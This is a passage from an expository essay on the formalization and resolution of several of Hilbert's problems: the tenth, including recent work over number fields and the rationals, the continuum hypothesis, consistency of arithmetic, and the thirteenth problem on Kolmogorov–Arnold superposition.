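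Hilbert probably did not notice this gap, because he seems to have expected a positive answer. Koymans and Pagano (2026), in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, connect the problem with his general hope of mechanizing mathematics. Poonen reports a more specific argument that a method for whole-number solutions would also yield one for fractional solutions, so someone who expected a method to exist would naturally ask for the whole-number version, as Hilbert did.

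### The definition of 1936 and the halting problem

In 1936 Alonzo Church in Princeton and Alan Turing in Cambridge independently proposed definitions of an algorithm. Church used the lambda calculus, a notation he had invented for defining functions and applying them to one another. Turing described an imaginary machine with a finite table of rules and an unlimited paper tape. At each step the machine reads one symbol on the tape, and the table determines what it writes, which way it moves and which rule comes next. Poonen's modern equivalent is a program of finite length on a computer that never breaks down and has unlimited time and memory.

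Turing showed that his definition and Church's pick out the same functions, and other definitions from the 1930s turned out to be equivalent too. This agreement is strong evidence for the Church–Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine can carry out every purely mechanical procedure. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "purely mechanical procedure" is an informal notion. Gödel did not accept Church's definition until he saw Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating by rule. The thesis has held up well since. Quantum computers don't contradict it, because an ordinary computer can reproduce their results, though perhaps far more slowly. The slowdown doesn't matter for Hilbert's problem, which set no time limit.

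The tenth problem then became an exact question. Is there a Turing machine that takes any polynomial with whole-number coefficients and correctly reports whether it equals zero for some whole-number values of its variables? This version kept everything Hilbert had asked for.

The definition also made it possible to prove that no process can do certain tasks. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Since a program is a finite text, one can give each program a number and use that number as an input. Suppose that a program T solves the halting problem. Then one can write a program H that takes a number x and uses T to find out whether program x stops on input x. If program x stops, H runs forever, and otherwise H stops. When H runs on its own number, it stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction,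 so T cannot exist.

The argument takes a few lines and adapts a trick that Georg Cantor published in 1891 to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. So mathematicians had the key idea before Hilbert's lecture, but they had no definition of a process to apply it to.

### Equations that describe sets

Logicians studied sets of whole numbers to connect programs with equations. A set is *Diophantine* if there is a polynomial p(a, x₁, …, xₙ) with whole-number coefficients such that a belongs to the set exactly when p(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has a solution in whole numbers x₁, …, xₙ.

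The composite numbers, which are the products of two whole numbers greater than 1, are an example. One might try the equation a = (u + 2)(v + 2), but u and v could be negative. With u = −3 and v = −9, the equation gives a = (−1)(−7) = 7, which is prime. The remedy is a theorem that Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770: every whole number from 0 upwards is a sum of four squares. Replacing u and v by sums of four squares gives

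a − (x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² + 2)(y₁² + y₂² + y₃² + y₄² + 2) = 0.

For a = 15, setting x₁ = 1 and the other x's to 0 makes the first bracket 3, and setting three of the y's to 1 and the fourth to 0 makes the second bracket 5. For a = 7 there is no solution, because 7 is prime and both brackets are at least 2.

The equation for composites does not help define the primes. A number greater than 1 is prime if that equation has no solution, whereas a Diophantine definition can only require that some equation has one. The powers of two pose the same problem. A positive number is not a power of two if it has an odd factor of at least 3, so a = (2u + 3)(v + 1), with u and v again replaced by sums of squares, defines the positive numbers that are not powers of two. But before 1970 nobody knew an equation for the powers of two, and the logician Alfred Tarski suspected that there was none.

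A set is *listable* if some program, left running forever, prints all its members and nothing else. Every Diophantine set is listable, since a program can try all values of a and the x's in turn and print each a that works. A set is *computable* if some program can determine, for any number, whether it belongs to the set. The set of numbers 2^p·3^x for which program p stops on input x is listable but not computable. A program can list these numbers by running every program on every input for more and more steps, but a program that could test any number for membership would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

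### From Davis's conjecture to Matiyasevich's proof

In 1949 Martin Davis conjectured that every listable set is Diophantine. This would settle the tenth problem, because the halting set would then consist of the values of a for which some polynomial equation p(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has a solution. A process that could identify those values would solve the halting problem, so no such process could exist.

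The conjecture covers far more than the tenth problem, and many mathematicians thought it too strong to be true. Hilary Putnam noticed that it implies there is a polynomial whose positive values are exactly the primes. If p(t, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has a solution exactly when the positive number t is prime, then t(1 − p²) is such a polynomial, because it is positive only where p = 0, and its value there is t. The conjecture also implies that equations of some fixed degree and number of unknowns are enough to describe every Diophantine set. Poonen reports that some people in the 1960s took this as evidence that the conjecture was false.

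In 1952 Julia Robinson proved that the relation c = a^b is Diophantine if there is any Diophantine relation between two numbers in which one grows roughly exponentially with the other. In 1961 Davis, Putnam and Robinson proved Davis's conjecture for the wider class of equations in which unknowns may also appear as exponents. After that, the question depended on finding one ordinary polynomial equation with the growth Robinson had described.

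In 1970 Matiyasevich, aged 22, proved that the relation m = F₂ₙ is Diophantine, where Fₙ is the nth Fibonacci number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, …, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The numbers F₂ₙ (1, 3, 8, 21, 55, …) grow by a factor of about 2.6 at each step. They are easy to recognise, because a positive number m is one of them exactly when 5m² + 4 is a square. For 21, for example, 5·441 + 4 = 2209 = 47². The hard part is to express the position n by an equation. Among other things, he used the fact that, for k of at least 3, the square of Fₖ divides Fₙ exactly when k·Fₖ divides n. For example, the fourth Fibonacci number is 3, and the first one divisible by 9 is 144, in position 12 = 4 × 3. Divisibility is easy to express by an equation, so equations about Fibonacci numbers can also restrict their positions.

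Later versions of the proof use Pell equations, which have the form x² − dy² = 1. The positive solutions of x² − 120y² = 1 have y = 1, 22, 483, 10,604, 232,805 and so on, growing about 22-fold at each step. The last digits of these five values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, matching their positions in the list. In general, if d = a² − 1, the nth value of y leaves the same remainder as n on division by a − 1. The third and thirteenth values therefore both end in 3, and the proof tells such cases apart with a divisibility fact like the one for Fibonacci numbers.

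Comparing two Pell equations then gives powers. The nth value of y is close to (2a)^(n−1) when a is large, so tripling a multiplies it by about 3^(n−1). With a = 100 the third value is 39,999, and with a = 300 it is 359,999. The ratio is 9.0002, which rounds to 3². In this way polynomial equations can express c = a^b, which was the missing step in the proof of Davis's conjecture.

The tenth problem therefore ended in a disproof. Mathlib contains a formal proof of Matiyasevich's step, and the full negative answer has been formally proved in Coq, another language for computer-checked proofs. Poonen points out that, because a program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, there is an explicit polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly if the hypothesis is false. The proof of November 2026 implies that this equation has no such solution.

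The result rules out a single method for all equations but allows methods for particular kinds. A method exists for equations in one unknown and for equations of degree 2 in any number of unknowns. Mathematicians expect one for equations in two unknowns, but nobody has proved that one exists. No method exists for equations of degree 4, and degree 3 was open in 2008. Hilbert's practical wish, to know whether the equations people actually meet have solutions, is still only partly fulfilled.

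### Where the 36 years went

Neither the formalization time of 36 years nor the answer time of 34 measures how long anyone worked on the problem.

Church and Turing were working on the decision problem of logic, not the tenth problem. Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had set out the decision problem in a 1928 textbook. It asks for a process that decides whether a given formula of basic logic is true under every interpretation of its symbols. Church and Turing each proved in 1936 that no such process exists, and their proofs needed a definition of "process" for the same reason that the tenth problem did.

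A positive answer to the decision problem would also have settled the tenth. If an equation has a solution, this fact can be proved from a short list of axioms of arithmetic, and the process would decide whether a statement follows from a finite list of axioms. The negative answer left the tenth open, because a special case of an unsolvable problem can still be solvable.

The definition therefore took about eight years, counting from the 1928 textbook. Before then, people interested in the tenth problem studied particular kinds of equations, which required no general notion of process. According to Koymans and Pagano, researchers turned to the possibility of a negative answer only after Gödel's and Turing's results. So most of the 36 years seem to have passed before anyone had a strong reason to define the word, which makes the long wait weak evidence of how hard it was to define.

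Eight years is probably too low, though. Church and Turing built on several decades of work in logic, including exact descriptions of what a formal proof is, and a mathematician who wanted the definition in 1900 would have had to do much of that work first. The two questions also both grew out of Hilbert's hope of mechanizing mathematics, so the definition came from work related to the tenth problem, though not from work on the problem itself.

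The answer time also includes years in which little happened. Emil Post remarked in 1944 that the tenth problem called for a proof of unsolvability, but no one had a plan that eventually worked until Davis made his conjecture in 1949, 13 years into the 34. Others used the new definition sooner. In 1947, 11 years after the definition, Andrei Markov and Post independently proved that no process can decide, for every algebraic system of a certain simple kind, whether two strings of symbols stand for the same element. This was the first problem outside logic and the theory of computation to be proved undecidable.

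### Other rings of integers

Before 1970, mathematicians had begun asking Hilbert's question about other number systems. These versions were precise from the start because "process" by then had an agreed meaning, but the best-known ones took more than half a century to answer.

A number field is formed by adding finitely many algebraic numbers, such as √2 or i, to the fractions and allowing all four operations of arithmetic. Each number field contains a ring of integers, which corresponds to the whole numbers among the fractions. For the field built from i, the ring consists of the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The natural strategy for proving that no general method can decide which equations have solutions in the ring is to find an equation over the ring that picks out the ordinary whole numbers. Any such method would then also decide ordinary Diophantine equations, which Matiyasevich's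 theorem rules out.

Pell equations do this for some rings but not for all. In 2002 Poonen showed that an elliptic curve, an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, can sometimes take their place. Two points on such a curve can be added to get a third. The rank of the curve is the number of independent points needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite number of exceptions. If the rank is 1, the points behave much like the whole numbers under addition. Poonen's method needs a curve that has rank 1 over both the fractions and the larger field. In 2010 Barry Mazur and Karl Rubin showed that suitable curves exist if the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns ranks, is true.

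Peter Koymans and Carlo Pagano removed that assumption in December 2024, using results about patterns in sets of numbers to prove that no such process exists for the ring of integers of any number field. Weeks later, Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman independently reached the same conclusion using abelian varieties, which are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. Koymans and Pagano's result also covers every infinite ring generated from finitely many elements by addition, subtraction and multiplication.

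### The rational numbers

The version for rational numbers, or fractions, was harder to settle. A fraction is a ratio of two whole numbers, so one can rewrite any question about rational solutions as a question about whole-number solutions. No general method exists for whole-number solutions, but equations over the rationals might still have been an easier special case. A Diophantine definition of the whole numbers within the rationals would rule this out. In 1992 Mazur proposed a conjecture about the shape of sets of rational solutions which implied that no such definition exists.

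On 6 October 2026 OpenAI included a negative answer for the rationals in its release of mathematical results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe the proof as 62 pages long and dependent on two other new results from the same release. To show that no process exists, the proof represents the whole number n by the point nP, the result of adding a point P to itself n times on an elliptic curve of rank 1, rather than defining the whole numbers within the rationals. Adding points then corresponds to adding numbers. In 2008 Poonen had identified the remaining obstacle as expressing multiplication in the same way.

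In *Why should Z be Diophantine in Q?*, Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) trace the main parts of the strategy in OpenAI's proof to a 2000 paper by Thanases Pheidas, which OpenAI's paper does not cite. Pheidas expected that an elliptic curve of rank 1, conditions on divisibility by primes, and an equation that restricts the denominators of fractions would together give a negative answer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also found a much shorter proof that assumes three well-known conjectures. OpenAI's proof does not need these conjectures, and its two supporting results each replace one of them. One shows that certain curves have the rational points the argument needs, and the other helps to bound the size of solutions.

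The checking of OpenAI's proof is weakest on those two results. Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, wrote on 19 November that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet verified the proof. Some specialists rely on it anyway. Sun (2026), in *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, takes the result as proved and uses its ingredients to show that no method can decide whether a polynomial equation has a rational solution, even for equations with 48 unknowns.

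The answer no longer depends on OpenAI's proof. On 5 November the mathematician Elliot Glazer released an AI-generated proof that the whole numbers have a Diophantine definition within the rationals, and several researchers were still checking it two weeks later. Ashay Burungale then produced a more readable proof, which Pasten and Vidaux consider safe to treat as complete. Bhargava and Burungale (2026) present a joint version in *A Diophantine definition of Z in Q*. It was inspired by OpenAI's approach but replaces both unverified results with theorems that other mathematicians published in 2017 and 2023.

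Bhargava and Burungale use the identity 2mn = (m + n)² − m² − n² to reduce multiplication to addition and squaring. They write down equations linking the points n₁P and n₂P that have a solution when n₂ = n₁². For any other n₂, a solution would force the coordinates of certain points on the curve to be simpler than they can be. The last step goes from points back to ordinary numbers. A fraction m/n in lowest terms that is not a whole number lies at least 1/n away from every whole number, so if it shares an interval shorter than 1/n with a whole number, it must be that whole number. Their equations guarantee such an interval. Their theorem also refutes Mazur's conjecture.

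For number fields larger than the rationals, Hilbert's question about solutions in the field is separate from the one about solutions in its ring of integers. Pasten and Vidaux have proved a negative answer for all fields built by adding a single square root, but only by assuming the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of three numbers a, b and c with a + b = c.

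## Problems 1 and 2: answers that changed what an answer could be

Logicians made the tenth problem exact without losing anything, but the first two problems changed more in the process. In the first, Hilbert asked how many real numbers there are, and in the second he asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. In both cases logicians had to fix a list of axioms, and then proved that nobody can derive the answer from that list. Experts still disagree about whether this answers Hilbert's questions. The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) gives both problems the status "It's complicated".

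### Sizes of infinity

Two sets have the same size, in Georg Cantor's sense, if one can pair off their members with none left over. The whole numbers and the even numbers have the same size, because each n pairs with 2n. In 1873 Cantor proved that no such pairing exists between the whole numbers and the real numbers (all the points on a line), so there is more than one size of infinity.

In a later version of Cantor's argument, each member y of a set X is assigned a subset f(y) of X. Let A be the set of all y that do not belong to their own f(y). If A were f(y) for some y, then that y would belong to A exactly if it did not, which is impossible. So every assignment misses at least one subset, and X has more subsets than members. There are as many real numbers as sets of whole numbers, so there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

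Mathematicians write ℵ₀ (aleph-zero) for the size of the set of whole numbers, and ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on for the next larger sizes. The number of real numbers is 2^ℵ₀, which is at least ℵ₁. The continuum hypothesis, which Cantor proposed in 1878, is that 2^ℵ₀ equals ℵ₁. Hilbert stated it as the claim that every infinite set of real numbers can be paired one-to-one with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers, so there is no size in between.

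Hilbert also wanted a proof of a second claim by Cantor, which he thought might be the key to the first. Cantor believed that the real numbers can be arranged so that every non-empty set of them has a first member. Their usual order doesn't work, because there is no smallest number greater than 0. Hilbert hoped that somebody would write down an arrangement that does.

### Axioms for sets, 1908 and 1922

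In 1900 mathematicians had no agreed list of axioms for sets, and most who used sets assumed that any collection one could describe was a set. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the collection of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this collection is a set, it is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Hilbert already knew of a similar difficulty when he wrote his list, since he remarks under the second problem that no consistent axioms can exist for the system of all Cantor's infinite sizes.

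As with the tenth problem, only a negative answer required the question to be made exact. To show that Cantor's conjecture could not be proved, mathematicians first had to specify what a proof may assume.

Ernst Zermelo proved in 1904 that every set has an arrangement of the kind Cantor wanted. He assumed that one can choose a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for choosing. Many mathematicians objected to this assumption, now known as the axiom of choice. In 1908 Zermelo published a list of axioms for set theory, partly to defend his proof. They state, for example, that sets with the same members are equal, that the subsets of any set form a set, and that an infinite set exists. To avoid Russell's contradiction, Zermelo allowed things that share a property to be collected only from within an existing set.

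His list required the property to be "definite" without defining the word, and it was too weak to prove that some useful infinite collections are sets. One of these consists of the set of whole numbers, the set of its subsets, the set of subsets of that, and so on. In 1922 Abraham Fraenkel and Thoralf Skolem each proposed adding the axiom that replacing every member of a set with some other set produces a set. Skolem also defined a property as definite if one can write it as a formula using only membership, equality and the basic words of logic. With one more axiom, added later in the decade, this is ZFC, the standard system (Z and F stand for Zermelo and Fraenkel, and C for choice).

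The first problem therefore took about 22 years to formalize. Skolem suspected even then that the axioms would not settle the continuum hypothesis, but the proof took another 41 years.

### The constructions of Gödel and Cohen

In 1938 Gödel showed that nobody can disprove the continuum hypothesis from ZFC. He built a structure in which both the axioms and the hypothesis hold, much as geometers had done for the parallel axiom. He started from the empty set and added sets in infinitely many stages, at each stage admitting only those that a formula can define from the sets already present. He proved that all the axioms of ZFC hold in the resulting universe, which he called L. The continuum hypothesis also holds in L because every real number in L appears at a stage with only countably many stages before it, meaning no more than there are whole numbers. There are ℵ₁ such stages, and each adds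 only countably many sets, so L contains just ℵ₁ real numbers.

Paul Cohen had to do the opposite in 1963 and add real numbers. He began with a structure M that satisfies the axioms but is countable when viewed from outside. A real number can be written as an endless string of 0s and 1s, and Cohen specified a new one through its finite beginnings. Call a collection of finite strings dense if every finite string can be extended to a string in the collection. The strings that contain 10,001 zeros in a row form a dense collection, and so do the strings that differ somewhere from a particular endless string in M. Since M contains only countably many dense collections, one can lengthen a string step by step so that it enters each of them in turn. The resulting endless string differs from every endless string in M, so it is new, and it has no regularity that one could describe within M.

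Cohen called this method forcing. He used it to add ℵ₂ new strings at once, and proved that the enlarged structure still satisfies the axioms and that ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ remain different sizes there. The continuum hypothesis is therefore false in that structure, so nobody can prove it from ZFC.

Together the two results show that the continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC. Both assume that ZFC is consistent, since anything follows from contradictory axioms. Variants of Cohen's construction give many other values for the number of real numbers. *Forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (Asperó and Schindler, 2025) lists ℵ₂₇₃₄₅₃₄₅₃₆₆₇₈₈₉ as one possible value. The Flypitch project has since formally proved Cohen's half in Lean, as *A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis* (2019) describes, and later the other half.

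Hilbert also wanted an explicit well-ordering of the real numbers. Zermelo proved that one exists, but his proof does not construct it. In the 1960s Solomon Feferman used forcing to show that ZFC does not guarantee that any formula defines one.

### Whether the first problem is closed

Hilbert asked whether a set of intermediate size exists, and he mentioned no axioms. Gödel and Cohen answered a different question, whether ZFC settles the matter. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* describes two camps that disagree about what follows. Pluralists, Cohen among them, think the independence proof closes the problem by showing that there is no answer. On their view, one may adopt either the hypothesis or its negation as an axiom, and neither choice is the correct one. Feferman came to a related conclusion because he thought the idea of an arbitrary subset of an infinite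 set was inherently vague, so that Hilbert's question was never definite.

Gödel thought the axioms were merely incomplete. He suspected that the continuum hypothesis was false and hoped new axioms would refute it. His candidates were large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Over the next 30 years these axioms settled many other questions that ZFC leaves open. But Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that the standard ones cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, because forcing can make it true or false while preserving the large cardinals.

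Large cardinals do imply Cantor's claim for a very wide class of definable sets of real numbers, none of which has an intermediate size. Mathematicians had proved this early on for closed sets (those that contain all their limit points) without any new axioms. Donald Martin pointed out that these results are poor evidence for the full hypothesis, because the proofs rely on a regular structure that arbitrary sets need not have.

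David Asperó and Ralf Schindler made the case for reopening the problem in a lecture to the logic section of the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia on 24 July 2026. In their abstract, reproduced in Mathematics Münster's *Looking back on ICM 2026* (2026), they promise reasons not to treat independence as "the last word in this story". One reason is aimed at formalists, who accept ZFC as the only source of truth about sets. They reply that a formalist must at least accept definite facts about finite objects, since "ZFC does not prove this statement" is such a fact. But some natural statements about finite objects are hard to justify without infinite sets, and some statements about real numbers require sets much further up the hierarchy. The continuum hypothesis concerns sets of real numbers, which appear only two levels above the finite sets. They ask where one should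 stop, and why.

The argument challenges formalism but does not refute it. A formalist can use infinite sets to prove facts about finite objects while assuming only that ZFC implies nothing false about them. That assumption does not imply that every question about infinite sets has an answer.

Asperó and Schindler's positive case rests on forcing axioms. In Cohen's construction one can always satisfy countably many dense collections. A forcing axiom states that, for a suitable class of constructions, one can satisfy ℵ₁ dense collections, which means roughly that many things forcing could add already exist. In 1984 Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah formulated the strongest such axiom, Martin's Maximum, which implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers. In the 1990s Hugh Woodin proposed an axiom called (∗), which comes partly from the study of infinite games and also implies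 that there are ℵ₂ real numbers. Nobody knew whether the two axioms were compatible until Asperó and Schindler proved, in a paper published in 2021, that a slightly stronger form of Martin's Maximum implies (∗). They think this agreement makes both axioms more natural, and they argue that there is no comparable case for ℵ₃ because the corresponding principles fail one level up.

Woodin, however, now favours V = Ultimate-L, an axiom that would make the continuum hypothesis true. This would make the size of the continuum ℵ₁, whereas an axiom he invented earlier makes it ℵ₂. It is unclear how much of his programme anyone can carry out. *Petrification in Contemporary Set Theory* notes that set theorists have no agreed method for choosing between new axioms, and Asperó and Schindler themselves list "What counts as a solution of the Continuum Problem?" as a question. The exact question has had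 a complete answer since 1963, but the remaining problem of which axioms to accept is vague.

In *The Generalized Continuum Hypothesis revisited*, Shelah proposes another response to the independence results. He considers them a negative solution that justifies reinterpreting the problem. Instead of counting all the subsets of a given size, he counts how many are needed to build the rest by combining relatively few at a time. Using ZFC alone, he proved that for sufficiently large sets this number is usually as small as it could be. He writes that a reader who accepts the new question is "trapped into admitting" that Shelah has solved Hilbert's first problem positively. But his theorem doesn't determine how many real numbers there are, which is what Cantor and Hilbert wanted to know.

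### The second problem and finitary proof

Hilbert used "arithmetic" to mean the real numbers, with the usual rules of calculation and axioms of continuity. He knew how to show that geometry is consistent, or free of contradiction. If we treat points as pairs or triples of numbers, any contradiction in geometry becomes one in arithmetic. He had nothing more basic to rely on for arithmetic, so he asked for a "direct" proof of its consistency. He was convinced that careful changes to known methods would provide one.

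In 1900, mathematicians lacked an exact account of a logical step, which Alfred North Whitehead and Russell largely supplied in *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913). Mathematicians also lacked a rule about what the consistency proof itself may assume. Henri Poincaré complained in 1906 that Hilbert's first sketch of a proof was circular, because it used mathematical induction to justify induction.

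Hilbert responded in 1921, when L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl were attacking the use of completed infinite collections in mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, he proposed to write all of mathematics as formal derivations and to prove, by "finitary" methods alone, that none of them ends in a contradiction. Finitary reasoning deals with finite strings of symbols that one can inspect completely. It can show, for example, that 11 followed by 111 gives the same string as 111 followed by 11. Derivations are also finite strings, so finitary reasoning applies to them even when they are about infinite sets. Hilbert imposed this restriction because a proof that used infinite collections would not have persuaded Brouwer, but the 1900 wording contains nothing like it.

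Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, explains how such a proof was supposed to work. Suppose somebody derives the false statement that 0 is not equal to 0. The derivation may contain an expression such as "the least number with property A", which refers to an infinite search. One first replaces this expression with 0 throughout. If this makes one of the axioms used false, the failure reveals an actual number with property A, and one can then use the least such number instead of 0. Every axiom used is now a true statement about particular numbers, and nobody can derive a falsehood from those.

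One correction is enough for a single expression, but when a derivation has many nested expressions, each correction may spoil an earlier one, so one must prove that the process eventually stops. Wilhelm Ackermann published a flawed proof in 1924. In 1928 Hilbert told the congress in Bologna that Ackermann and John von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory, and that for the real numbers only an elementary theorem remained to be proved. He was far too optimistic, after having been far too pessimistic about 2^√2 around 1920.

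### Gödel's second theorem

Logicians usually discuss the second problem for Peano arithmetic, a system of axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. This system is weaker than the one Hilbert had in mind. Gödel gave every formula and every derivation a code number, so that a statement about derivations becomes a statement about whole numbers. The consistency of a system T then becomes the sentence "no number is the code of a derivation of 0 = 1 in T", written Con(T).

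Gödel's second theorem, published in 1931, is that T contains no derivation of Con(T) if T is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a program can recognise. The proof uses a sentence G that is true exactly if T contains no derivation of G. Gödel's first theorem shows that if T is consistent, it contains no derivation of G. The argument is simple enough to carry out inside T, so a derivation of Con(T) in T would give one of G, which cannot exist.

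Von Neumann heard Gödel announce his first incompleteness theorem in Königsberg in September 1930, proved the second independently and concluded that Hilbert's programme had failed. Gödel was more cautious and left open the possibility that some finitary methods go beyond any particular formal system. But since about 1934, almost everyone has agreed that the methods Hilbert's school had accepted as finitary all fit within Peano arithmetic. If so, no proof using those methods can show that Peano arithmetic is consistent, let alone the stronger axioms for the real numbers.

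### Gentzen's proof and the meaning of "finitary"

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent. His method transforms any supposed derivation of a contradiction into a simpler one, and assigns each derivation a weight that falls with each simplification. If the weights cannot fall forever, the process must end in a derivation too simple to produce a contradiction.

Whole numbers are too simple to serve as weights. Pairs of numbers allow more complex orderings, in which the first numbers are compared and the second only break ties. The pair (2, 1) can fall to (1, 1,000,000), but the first number can drop only finitely often, so any falling sequence of pairs ends. Gentzen needed expressions such as ω^(ω² + 1) + ω·3, where ω stands for the order type of the whole numbers and exponents can be stacked to any finite height. Logicians call the length of this ordering ε₀. Every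 expression is finite, and a simple procedure can compare any two. Peano arithmetic proves that falling sequences must end for each fixed height of the stack, but not for all heights at once. The only additional principle Gentzen's proof assumes is that they end for all heights.

Whether he solved the second problem, at least for the whole numbers, depends on whether that principle is finitary. Hilbert gave examples of finitary reasoning but no general definition, and later logicians have disagreed about what counts as finitary.

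| Proposed by | What counts as finitary | Does Gentzen's proof qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Parsons | Addition, multiplication and a limited form of recursion, without exponentiation | No |
| Tait | Functions that a program can compute with loops of a length fixed in advance | No |
| Kreisel | Everything that Peano arithmetic can prove | No |
| Gentzen, Takeuti | Induction up to ε₀ as well | Yes |

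Under the first three readings, the problem is closed because what Hilbert wanted has been proved impossible. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) describes this verdict as "widely (though not universally) accepted". Under the fourth, Gentzen gave Hilbert what he asked for for the whole numbers, and the real numbers are a further task. Hilbert's 1900 wording supports neither side, because it did not limit the methods in this way. With no limit at all, the consistency of Peano arithmetic would be easy to prove, since the whole numbers satisfy its axioms and true axioms cannot lead to a contradiction. But this argument takes the infinite collection of whole numbers for granted, which is what Hilbert's critics objected to.

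The dates also depend on how Problem 2 is read. If the exact question is whether a system T can prove Con(T), Gödel stated and answered it in the same paper, so the formalization time is 31 years and the answer time is zero. If the question is whether a finitary proof exists, it still has no agreed exact statement.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that the sentence Con(T) is stronger than what Hilbert meant. Some structures that satisfy Peano's axioms contain infinitely large elements besides the ordinary whole numbers, and one of these may behave like the code of a contradiction even though it encodes no real derivation. Artemov therefore replaces the single sentence with a series of statements that 0 is not the code of a derivation of 0 = 1, that 1 is not, and so on. He gives a procedure that produces a proof of each statement within Peano arithmetic, and he proves,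 also within Peano arithmetic, that the procedure always works. He does not dispute Gödel's theorem, but he concludes that arithmetic can establish its own consistency in Hilbert's sense.

Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the method to set theory but also shows that the existence of such a procedure does not by itself establish consistency. Even a contradictory theory has one, because every statement follows from a contradiction. The case for consistency therefore depends on Artemov's further argument that a given derivation cannot end in 0 = 1. That argument uses definitions of truth for formulas about all whole numbers, which go beyond finitary reasoning as Tait or Parsons understands it. It may show that Peano arithmetic can justify itself in a sense Gödel's theorem does not exclude, but it would not have met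 Hilbert's 1921 demand.

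## Problems 13, 20 and 21: solved under one reading and not under another

The thirteenth, twentieth and twenty-first problems each ask whether something exists. The answer depends on how wide a class one searches, not on disputed axioms. The thirteenth depends on which functions a formula may contain, the twentieth on what counts as a solution, and the twenty-first on which differential equations qualify. In each case, mathematicians found an example by searching a wider class, but they broadly agree that the wider class was the right one only for the twentieth.

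### Problem 13: an equation with three coefficients

Hilbert took the thirteenth problem from nomography, a method of solving equations with printed charts. A flat chart can show a function of two variables as a family of curves, and the user can carry a result from one chart to the next. A function of three variables such as (a + b)c can therefore be worked out with two charts. Hilbert thought that probably no finite chain of charts would produce the roots of the general seventh-degree equation.

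That equation has seven coefficients, but only three of them matter. Replacing x by x minus a seventh of the x⁶ coefficient removes the x⁶ term. A more elaborate substitution, whose coefficients one can find by taking roots, removes the x⁵ and x⁴ terms as well, and rescaling x makes the constant term 1. This leaves

x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0.

William Rowan Hamilton published this reduction in 1836. The same method leaves one coefficient in degree 5 and two in degree 6, so degree 7 is the first case with more than two. Hilbert asked whether x, as a function of a, b and c, can be built from functions of two variables.

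### The theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold

In 1956 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proved that one can build every continuous function, of any number of variables, from continuous functions of three. His 19-year-old student Vladimir Arnold reduced the three to two, which disproved Hilbert's conjecture for continuous functions. In 1957 Kolmogorov found a stronger form. For every continuous function f of three variables between 0 and 1,

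f(a, b, c) = g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂) + … + g₇(s₇), where sₖ = αₖ(a) + βₖ(b) + γₖ(c).

All 28 functions on the right are continuous and have one variable, so addition is the only operation that combines two quantities. The 21 inner functions α, β and γ are the same for every f, and only the seven outer functions g depend on f. Multiplication of positive numbers can also be reduced to addition and functions of one variable, since abc = e^(ln a + ln b + ln c).

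The proof divides the cube of points (a, b, c) into small blocks separated by thin gaps. It chooses α₁, β₁ and γ₁ so that s₁ sends different blocks to intervals that do not overlap. The function g₁ can then be set separately for each block, to a quarter of the value of f there. This misses the points in the gaps, so the proof uses seven families of blocks, with the gaps shifted so that each coordinate falls into a gap of at most one family. A point has three coordinates, so at least four of the seven families cover it, and their four quarters add up to roughly the right value. The other three families can each add an error of up to a quarter of the largest value of f, so the total error is at most about three quarters of that value. Repeating the procedure on the remaining error with finer blocks reduces it by the same factor each time, so the error tends to zero.

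The inner functions have to keep blocks apart at every scale, which makes them very jagged. The theorem fails if the functions must be smoother. In 1954 Anatoli Vitushkin proved that some functions of three variables with continuous first derivatives cannot be built from functions of two variables of the same kind. Hilbert reported a similar result in 1900 for analytic functions, those that a power series describes.

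The theorem is not specific to the seventh-degree equation. The same formula works for a root of an equation of degree 100, or for the temperature at each point of a room. The theorem also requires a function with a single value at each point, which a root does not always give. For example, as a complex number a travels once around 0, the root √a of x² = a changes continuously into −√a. In *Resolvent degree, Hilbert's 13th Problem and geometry*, Farb and Wolfson (2018) conclude that Kolmogorov and Arnold removed only a local obstacle, and that the problem for the whole range of coefficients remains open.

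### The algebraic reading and resolvent degree

A function is algebraic if it satisfies a polynomial equation whose coefficients are polynomials in its variables. For example, √a is an algebraic function of one variable, and the root x above is an algebraic function of three. Under the algebraic reading, the thirteenth problem is to determine whether one can compute x using only arithmetic and algebraic functions of at most two variables.

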